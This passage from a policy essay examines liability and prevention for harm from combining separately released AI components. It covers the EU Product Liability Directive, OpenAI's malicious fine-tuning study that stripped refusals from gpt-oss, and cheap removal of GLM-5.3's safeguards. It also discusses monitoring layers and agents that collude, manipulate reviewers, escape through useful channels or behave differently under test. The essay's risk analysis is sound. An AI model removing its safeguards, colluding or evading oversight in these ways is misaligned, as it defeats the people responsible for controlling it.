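The residents would have a better claim under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction published in May changed the date from 9 December. A 1985 directive still governs older products.

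EU countries have until 9 December to write the new rules into national law. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress, so the rules may not be in force everywhere on time.

Software is a product under the directive, even when customers only use it over the internet, and its maker is liable without proof of carelessness. The residents would have to show that Group A's system was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect harmed them. A court must consider the system's ability to learn or gain new features after release and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. In the directive's explanatory recitals, the European Parliament and Council add that companies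 should still have to pay for the harm if they build products that can start behaving in unexpected ways, as Group A seems to have done.

One of Group A's two possible defences is that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, as it did here. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing this, but not if the defect came from software, an update or a substantial modification within its control. Control covers components that the manufacturer adds or agrees to, but the recitals exclude those that it merely doesn't prohibit or makes technically possible to add. If Group A runs the system on its own servers and the system adopts the algorithm there, Group A is probably in control. It may not be if customers run the system at home and install whatever they like.

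The other defence is that scientific knowledge at the time wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is objective, so Group A's ignorance of the algorithm wouldn't help. After Group B published, someone could in principle have tested the two together, so the defence may be weak if Group A still controlled its system then. Countries may drop this defence under certain conditions. Finland plans to continue without it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

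Group B would probably owe the residents nothing. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and the recitals add that "mere source code" is information rather than a product. If a company builds free software into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer who wrote it, is liable for defects in that software. Group B could be liable alongside Group A if it had sold its algorithm as a finished component and a defect in that component made the system defective. But it would have a defence if the fault lay in how Group A designed the whole product. An algorithm that is safe on its own may not be defective at all.

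A third party that joins the components can also be liable. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. Where safety rules set no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates or increases a danger. The amount of computing power used doesn't matter, so a company that removed GLM-5.3's safeguards, at a cost of about $1,200, could count as the manufacturer even though the modification would fall far below the AI Act's computing threshold.

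When several parties are liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so the residents could collect full compensation from any one of them that could pay. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes because a third party contributed, and it can't use a licence to exclude its liability to injured people. It may have trouble recovering money from a small software supplier, because the directive lets the two agree in advance that the manufacturer won't seek it. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the residents only need to show that a defect is likely, and Group A then has to prove otherwise. Courts can also order Group A to disclose its records.

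The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but only for individuals. The residents could recover the cost of their illnesses and burst pipes. The businesses couldn't claim for a week's lost income, and a company in Hugging Face's position would have no claim under the directive either.

The directive also leaves a gap when amateurs supply and run the software. Suppose a hobbyist at home runs an OpenClaw agent with free skills, and the combination hurts a neighbour. If volunteers supplied the program and the skills outside commerce, the directive doesn't cover them, nor does it cover the hobbyist, who isn't selling anything. The only commercial supplier may be the company behind the model, which could argue that its model was safe when sold. The neighbour could still sue the hobbyist for negligence under national law, but would first have to find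 out who the hobbyist is.

### State laws in the United States

In the United States, claims for compensation rest mainly on state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act add duties for companies that develop the most advanced models. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast these laws with the EU's approach because the state laws' heavier duties depend on the type of developer rather than on how the developer classifies a particular system. This avoids arguments about a system's intended purpose, but it leaves out small companies that build very capable agents.

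As enacted in 2025, SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not "materially contribute" to it. This implies that harm from such a combination counts if the model did contribute materially.

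Group A, if large enough, might therefore have to plan for such a combination. A small group that published only an algorithm would have no duty under either state's law, and neither law makes anyone responsible for examining separate releases together. The lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in are unlikely to settle how courts should divide liability among separate suppliers, because OpenAI controlled all the agents involved.

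### Proposals for dividing liability

Kolt suggests dividing liability according to each party's ability to prevent harm and to pay for it. Courts could consider a party's access to safety tests, its power to change the agent, and its technical and financial resources. Group A would pay most or all of the residents' losses, since it could have restricted what its system learned and has far more money than the students in Group B. The residents wouldn't have to settle who was more to blame.

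But the two criteria can point to different parties. If the students had been the only people who understood the danger, they could have prevented the harm most cheaply, but they couldn't have paid for it. Making the richest party pay would compensate the residents without giving future students a reason to be careful. It might also encourage large companies to leave risky products to smaller ones with little to lose. Kolt similarly worries that holding specialised agents to a higher standard of care could drive well-resourced developers out of that market.

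Compulsory insurance would compensate victims when defendants can't pay. It could also encourage care if insurers charged more for systems that adopt outside software without approval. But insurers set prices from past losses, and a new combination has none. One widely used component could also produce thousands of claims at once. The requirement would have to fall on companies like Group A, because few researchers would buy a policy before publishing a paper.

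A compensation fund is the only one of these proposals that doesn't need an identifiable defendant. The Product Liability Directive allows EU countries to create such funds, preferably financed without public money, for people who can't get compensation because nobody is liable or the liable party is insolvent. A fund could pay the hobbyist's neighbour. But if every developer paid the same contribution, none would save money by being careful, and varying the contributions by risk would raise the same problem that insurers face.

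Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, want regulators to oversee the whole supply chain. They argue that individually reasonable choices can combine to cause harm, so holding only the final user responsible makes that user answer for risks it can't understand or control. Regulators could make the companies they oversee require information and cooperation from suppliers by contract, as British financial regulators already do for outsourced computing. They could also regulate suppliers directly, which Britain has allowed since 2025 for technology companies whose failure could threaten its financial system.

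Reed and colleagues recognise that AI suppliers will resist making promises about unpredictable agents, that foreign governments may object to the regulation of their companies, and that regulators may lack the expertise to combine the information they receive. An even simpler problem is that Groups A and B do not form a supply chain. Group A never bought anything from Group B, so there is no contract to improve and no supplier for a regulator to designate.

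### Harmless publication and unsurvivable harm

Making Group B liable would close that gap, but it might also stop much useful research. Suppose researchers publish 10,000 free algorithms a year. Each is worth $50,000 to other people, but one of them, which nobody can identify in advance, completes a system that does $100 million of damage. If whoever published that algorithm always had to pay for the damage, each author would face an expected cost of $10,000 and earn nothing from publishing. Many would keep their work to themselves. If all of them did, the public would lose $500 million of benefits to avoid $100 million of damage.

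The figures are invented, and a worse disaster would reverse the result. The objection is strongest against liability without fault, because authors who can't tell which algorithm is dangerous can reduce their liability only by publishing less. A rule that applied only to authors who knew of a specific danger, or ignored clear signs of one, would deter far fewer harmless releases. But it would also make an author who never looked for the danger safer from a lawsuit than one who looked and found something ambiguous.

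No rule about damages can deal with human extinction, the accident Critch and Krueger had in mind, because nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case. The threat of damages weakens long before that point, once the harm exceeds what a company can pay. If a company with $10 billion has a system with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected bill is only $100 million because it can't pay more than it has. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would prevent ten times that much expected harm.

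The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger harm. This would give developers a reason to guard against disasters too large for any company to pay for. In the heating case, Group A might owe far more than the residents' $10 million. But the remedy requires a smaller accident to happen first, and when components are released separately, the fatal combination may be the first to do any harm. American courts also rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, which in this case would limit the extra award to less than $100 million.

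## Finding and preventing dangerous combinations

Damages come too late if the first accident is fatal, so somebody would have to identify the dangerous combination before it forms. Critch and Krueger call for "well-deliberated and respected assessments" of whether any publicly available algorithms and hardware could combine into MPAI. They give this remedy one sentence and don't say who should make the assessments or how.

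To prevent the accident in Critch and Krueger's example, an assessor would have needed access to both Group A's system and Group B's algorithm, and a reason to consider them together. The assessor would also have had to finish before the system began using the algorithm, because a prepotent system is unstoppable by definition. Someone would then have had to act on the assessor's warning, which is presumably why Critch and Krueger want the assessments to be respected.

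Timing is especially difficult because an assessor who looks only at public algorithms can't start until Group B publishes, and Group A's system might find the algorithm that same day. So either the assessor has to see the algorithm before publication, or Group A has to stop its system from using anything unassessed.

### The size of the search

A collection of n components contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples:

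| Public components | Pairs | Triples | New pairs from one more release | New triples from one more release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 |

If each test cost $100, an invented and rather low figure, testing every pair among 100 components would cost $495,000, and testing every triple among 1,000 would cost about $16.6 billion. Real collections are far larger. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues put the number of text-generation models on Hugging Face at more than 200,000, which makes about 20 billion pairs, not counting tools or datasets.

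An assessor who had already tested all existing combinations would only need to test each new release against the existing stock. Testing pairs this way is almost manageable, at 1,000 tests per release for a stock of 1,000, but testing triples is not.

Most of these tests would be pointless, since two translation programs, for example, are unlikely to become dangerous together. An assessor would do better to start with the systems closest to a danger threshold, list the abilities each one lacks, and test only the components that might supply them. Suppose ten systems are close, each lacks three known abilities, and 20 of the 1,000 public components might supply each missing ability. The assessor would then run 10 × 3 × 20 = 600 tests, instead of the 499,500 needed to test every pair of components. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) similarly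 recommends particular attention to "bottleneck capabilities", the ones that most directly determine whether a given harm is possible.

This shortcut would have caught the original case if Group A had known which ability its system lacked and told the assessor, and if Group B had described its algorithm clearly enough for someone to see the connection. Companies may be reluctant to publish what their products can't do. The shortcut also misses gaps nobody has identified, and pairs of releases that fill a gap only when combined. It would probably overlook a better way of coordinating agents, because no single agent gains an ability from it. A method can also look irrelevant to the gap it fills. For example, someone looking for a way to make a system plan further ahead might well ignore a voting scheme for catching small errors.

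Critch and Krueger were right to include hardware in the assessment. Some algorithms show their full effect only at large scale, so the assessor would need a great deal of computing power or a reliable way to extrapolate from small tests.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The most thorough published attempt to test what outsiders could turn a released model into is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it published in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could before its release, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build a comparable one from scratch.

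The study covered biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas that OpenAI's safety framework tracks. The team first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its other abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, some of which other groups had published. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions.

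OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" risk level, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. Training on hacking puzzles made little difference. The altered model still scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

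Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The team didn't give the rival open models the same malicious training, which tilted the comparison somewhat against gpt-oss and makes the conclusion more convincing.

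The team tested one combination of different companies' work, a Perplexity research product apparently built on DeepSeek's R1. They used it only for comparison, to estimate how much web access could add to an open model. They acknowledge that more elaborate scaffolds, or combining gpt-oss with other language models, might have produced higher scores. The study therefore estimates what OpenAI's own staff could achieve with one component in the summer of 2025, which may differ from what outsiders could achieve with it later.

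The third area, self-improvement, is closest to Group A's system, which became dangerous by improving itself. The team left it out because gpt-oss was far below the "High" level and a little extra training was unlikely to change that. This was reasonable for gpt-oss, but a developer in Group A's position would have to test for self-improvement. If Group A had run a perfect study of this kind the day before Group B published, its system would still have passed.

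Comparing a release with what is already public can also miss risk that builds up over many releases. Suppose the best open model scores 0 on a scale where the danger threshold is 10, and every developer may publish a model that scores 1 point more than the current best. The tenth such release reaches the threshold, although none of the ten looked like a large step. Wallace and colleagues warn about this gradual increase, which is very close to what Critch and Krueger meant by "AI pollution", and recommend that developers consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase from each release.

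Comparisons with closed models also go out of date. A year after the gpt-oss study, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. A rule that allowed any open release weaker than the best closed model would therefore permit much more today than in 2025.

### Safety margins and re-testing

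A test on release day measures what a system can do with the components that exist on that day. A safety margin is an attempt to allow for later ones. If T is the danger threshold and M the margin, the developer releases component A only if:

D(W + A) < T − M

How long a margin lasts depends on how quickly other people's methods improve. Anthropic informally estimated that post-training enhancements are equivalent to tripling training compute each year. At that rate, a ninefold margin would last two years and a fivefold margin about 18 months. But this rate is an average, and some of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were each equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute, so publication of a single new enhancement that large would immediately eliminate either margin.

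Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models need a larger margin than closed ones, since the developer can't restrict or withdraw them later. They would treat an open model as having crossed a threshold at a lower level of capability. They give no number for the difference and leave it to an overall judgment of where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. In some areas there may be little room left for a margin. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that on one of OpenAI's biology tests in 2025, the best models, open and closed, were within five percentage points of the company's estimate for human experts.

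The alternative is to test again. If a developer tests every 90 days and outside releases arrive evenly over time, a dangerous combination will exist for an average of 45 days before the next test. Tests triggered by events can find it sooner. Tse and colleagues want a developer to re-test after any material change in its training data, post-training methods, model design, agent abilities or form of release. These are all changes to the developer's own model or its release, so the list would not have required Group A to test its system when Group B published an algorithm.

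However, Group A could have treated adopting an outside method as a change to its own system. It could have let an isolated copy try each new method, tested the copy, and allowed the method into the real system only if the copy stayed below the threshold. This would probably have caught the original case. Group A wouldn't have needed to know that Group B existed, search millions of combinations, or persuade anyone else to cooperate.

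Re-testing an isolated copy of an agent after each new skill would be burdensome for agents that install skills all the time, and the isolation would have to hold even if the copy became dangerous. The tests might also fail to bring out the new ability. Tse and colleagues point out that leading models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use. If customers download the system and run it themselves, each would have to follow the same procedure. Re-testing an open-weight model can warn people and inform the next release, but developers can't recall the version they already released.

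### What developers' safety frameworks cover

Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, wrote a framework that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may publish the weights of a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. A model is green only if the risk is acceptable both for the model itself and for the versions other people are likely to make from it.

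This framework comes fairly close to covering combinations, because the changes it tells developers to consider include merging the model with another and using its outputs to train another. But Tse and colleagues don't ask developers to search for releases that would complement their model. The framework also applies only to open-weight models near the frontier, so it would have required nothing of Group B.

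They also left loss-of-control risks out of their risk identification because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes these risks worse than closed release does. The red lines they borrow from a companion framework do include loss of control, so a model that crossed one would still fail. The exclusion still seems questionable, because a developer can switch off a closed model but not one that others have downloaded.

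Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 has been cited as an example of good practice. The two-week delay gave security partners time to find problems in the unmodified model. It did little to limit what others could do with the model later, as Anthropic showed by removing the safeguards with few resources.

The leading closed developers have their own frameworks, most of which concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The frameworks differ in how often the company tests its models and how large a buffer it leaves below its thresholds. Each company usually assesses its own model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's framework, under which the company checks its "most advanced models" for abilities such as planning and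 tool use that might precede dangerous ones.

In January 2026, Kaunismaa and colleagues reported that the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not mention protections against harmful combinations of models. The companies were mainly guarding against attacks on their own services and theft of their weights.

This probably still holds for OpenAI. The company published an additional *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, but stated that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Version 2 of that older framework dates from April 2025, nine months before the finding. The new framework has risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, but no separate tier for combinations.

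Anthropic's position is less clear. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, has sections on industry-wide safety, external review and commitments related to competitors. None of its headings refers to other developers' components, but the text under them might. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of its risk reports. A reviewer who thought of it could ask what the model might do with another developer's algorithm.

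These companies consider some of what outsiders might add. OpenAI did so in its gpt-oss study, and signatories of the EU's code of practice must test their models with tools and scaffolds. But a test with the developer's own scaffold, or with a typical one, would not have revealed what Group B's algorithm could do.

### Models that are harder to extend

A developer can also try to make a gap hard to fill. Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable methods, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. They cite studies in which filtered models resisted malicious fine-tuning much better than models that developers had tried to repair after training.

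Removing only part of the relevant training data seems to achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training, and Wallace and colleagues found no noticeable effect on its biology scores compared with a similar model trained without the reduction. Attempts to remove knowledge from a finished model have also been fragile. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone the effects of some of the best methods.

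Even careful filtering works poorly against combinations. A filtered model can still use dangerous information from a search tool or database, so one developer's tool may restore what another developer removed. Filtering is also designed to remove knowledge, but Group A's system lacked a cognitive ability, and it is hard to see which documents Group A could have deleted to stop the system from learning a better way to think.

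### Testing and monitoring whole systems

If components that are safe on their own can be dangerous in combination, an obvious response is to test the combined system. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that auditors usually examine either a model on its own or a finished application from the outside, and so miss how the components interact. They use "cascade" to describe how components' effects build on one another.

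One example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another firm's classifier labels all this a mental health crisis, and an open-weight model writes a reply based on that label. The company ends up with a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress, even though each component did roughly what its maker intended.

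Neumann and Singh want auditors to trace both how effects pass between components and which organisation controls each one. Knowing who controls a component helps in deciding who should fix a problem. But each organisation usually sees only its own components, and an agent may choose its tools while it is running, so the system an auditor examined may no longer exist a day later. Such an audit would have caught the original case only if somebody had already combined Group A's system and Group B's algorithm for the auditor. It is better suited to stable products with known suppliers.

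Tomašev and colleagues propose continuous protection for networks of agents, in four layers:

1. Market design sets the rules under which agents trade and cooperate. Agents work in a controlled environment, reach outside data through approved gateways, and carry an identity tied to a legal owner. Automatic circuit breakers slow or stop them when activity becomes abnormal.
2. Baseline agent safety sets minimum standards that each agent must meet before it may join, such as resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to shut it down.
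3. Monitoring and oversight looks for problems that the rules failed to prevent, using automated tools and independent human inspectors.
4. Regulatory mechanisms supply liability, insurance, technical standards and international agreements from outside.

Having several layers helps because each will sometimes fail. If each layer misses 20% of dangerous events and the failures are independent, all four miss only 0.2^4, or 0.16%. If they share a blind spot, they could all miss the same 20%. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that the failures have to be largely uncorrelated. A combination that nobody has imagined is the kind of event that all four might miss together.

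In the third layer, inspectors would look for signs that a group of agents is acquiring abilities its members lack. They could track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. They could also map which agents deal with which, and look for clusters that become stable and closely connected. A sudden jump in problem-solving would be more worrying if the group was also accumulating resources. Tomašev and colleagues would keep some of the measures secret, because capable agents might otherwise learn to stay just below the limits.

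Ordinary division of labour produces some of the same signs, since any useful team does things its members can't do alone. Inspectors would get many false alarms unless they focused on how wide a range of tasks the group could handle. The signs also appear only after the group has begun to acquire the ability. That may be early enough for a patchwork that grows gradually, but it would be too late for Group A's system, which became unstoppable in one step.

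The gateway in the first layer would have been more useful to Group A, because it acts before the combination forms. If the system could have reached outside material only through an approved channel, somebody could have examined Group B's algorithm first. The gateway has a weakness that Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. Agents are valuable mainly because they can affect the outside world, and every useful channel is also a possible way out. They suggest that humans should approve important actions, but admit that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. An OpenClaw agent on someone's home computer would be outside the controlled environment.

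*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) develops the same approach with a "governance graph", which specifies who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry penalties and how evidence is kept. The paper mostly addresses agents that behave well alone but collude when they meet. Penalties could discourage collusion, but only if someone can still impose them. The system wouldn't detect a new ability in an agent unless the rules included a test for one.

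Critch and Russell go further and argue that humanity will eventually need one or more institutions that can observe how computing and communications systems interact worldwide. They compare this with food and drug regulation in the United States, where a public agency classifies and tests products while shops and pharmacies must keep clear records. Companies would report their use of computing resources much as they already report their use of money or controlled substances. One proposal they cite, from Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, would require reports on clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs above 10^27 bit operations and models with more than 100 billion parameters.

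The institution would also assess whether people could still shut down or redirect the automated economy. The proposal therefore suits the production web, which forms over years and leaves traces in many companies' records. It suits Groups A and B much less well. Group A might have to report its computers, but Group B would never appear in the records, because publishing an algorithm takes almost no computing power. Critch and Russell think that interpreting such records would require a new discipline combining control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory.

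### Staged release, registry checks and shared findings

Staged release means giving a component to a small group before everyone else. Developers mostly use it for models, but it might work even better for algorithms, because Group B could have sent its algorithm privately to the operators of the strongest systems a month before publication. Group A would then have had time to try it on an isolated copy of its system. Of the measures that require the two groups to cooperate, this is probably the easiest that would have prevented the accident.

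It depends on Group B knowing whom to ask and on Group A bothering to run the test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists staged deployment, tests of deliberately altered models and methods for studying how models spread as unsolved problems, so Group B had no established procedure to follow.

Registries such as ClawHub are another place to look for combinations, though their current scanners examine one skill at a time and often disagree. Testing every pair of ClawHub's 65,175 skills would take about 2.1 billion tests. But an agent with 20 skills has only 190 pairs, and many users presumably install the same popular skills. A registry that recorded which skills people install together could test the common combinations first. It would miss rare combinations, and it would have missed Group B's algorithm if Group B had published it as a paper instead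 of a skill.

Tse and colleagues also see model-hosting platforms as one of the main remaining ways to control models after release. The platforms could require users to identify themselves before downloading certain models and watch for altered versions. This control is loose because people who upload an altered model don't always keep the original's restrictions, and copies can move to other sites.

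Developers could also share what they find. A company that runs a closed model can see how some customers combine it with outside tools. Tse and colleagues suggest using evidence of abuse on closed systems to infer what people may be doing with similar open ones, and Tomašev and colleagues propose shared databases of weaknesses and incidents. Even rival countries might be able to share findings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the management of open-weight models an "area of mutual interest", since the models cross borders and no single developer can control them.

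### Open research, power and competition

Checks before publication would burden researchers whose work is harmless. Suppose that one of 10,000 algorithms published in a year is dangerous in combination with others, and that a test always detects it but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The test would flag about 100 harmless algorithms along with the dangerous one. If waiting for a second opinion delayed each harmless algorithm by three months, the delays would add up to 25 years.

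The burden would be much lighter if the test applied only to algorithms that might fill a known gap in a system near the threshold. With 200 such algorithms a year, there would be about two false alarms. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend lighter checks for open-weight models well below the frontier. However, the assessor will sometimes exempt an algorithm that turns out to matter. That may be acceptable if the resulting combination is moderately harmful, but it is harder to defend if the combination could cause extinction.

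A second worry is that these measures would concentrate power. If groups like Group B must show their algorithms to the largest companies before publishing, those companies get a month's head start on using them. An assessor with authority to block publication could also favour established firms. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or even a patchwork AGI, might capture a central oversight system and disable it or turn it into a weapon.

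Critch and Russell would divide oversight among several independent bodies. This seems sensible, although the bodies can disagree or each assume that another is dealing with the problem. An assessor could also test Group B's algorithm on Group A's system without giving Group A a copy. This would remove the head start, provided that the assessor didn't work for Group A's competitors. They leave open whether the public, governments, an international organisation or a professional body should see the worldwide reports. Making the reports public would protect best against capture, but it would also expose commercial secrets and possible targets.

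Competition law limits what developers can do together. An agreement between rivals to delay their products can be illegal even if they think the delay is good for everyone, and sharing details about future products can also break the law. The safest arrangement is probably for an independent assessor to collect this information, tell each developer about the dangers involving its own product, and let each decide separately what to do.

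A warning from the assessor should be enough if Group A was about to release its system because it didn't know about the danger. But if most of the harm would fall on other people, Group A might release the system despite the warning. The developers could then agree on a delay if competition law allowed it, or a regulator could impose one on all of them.

### A list of hazardous combinations

A successful assessment would produce a list of public components that become dangerous when combined, and publishing it would give instructions to anyone who wanted to cause harm. This would be more dangerous than publishing an ordinary software flaw, because a software company can usually fix the flaw, but nobody can withdraw an algorithm or model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

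Wallace and colleagues described their malicious training of gpt-oss only in general terms and did not release the altered weights. They judged that the value of openness about the method outweighed the help it might give an attacker. Tomašev and colleagues would allow only vetted human overseers and approved monitoring systems to use their shared databases.

Critch and Krueger warn that if researchers come to regard any discussion of extreme risks as spreading dangerous information, they will find it harder to work together on preventing those risks. A restricted list would also be of little use to a small team like Group B, because nobody would think to vet it.

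The assessor could instead let developers submit a component before release and tell them only whether it appears in a known dangerous combination. Group B would learn that it should delay its release, but not why. An attacker could try to reconstruct the list by submitting one component after another, so the assessor would have to check identities and limit the number of submissions. Even a single warning would show an attacker that the component was worth investigating.

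Often the assessor wouldn't need to warn Group B. If Group A still controlled its system, the assessor could tell Group A privately, and Group A could block the algorithm or change the system before Group B published. Once both parts are public and people can run them on their own computers, there is no one left to tell privately, so the assessor must either warn the public or say nothing.
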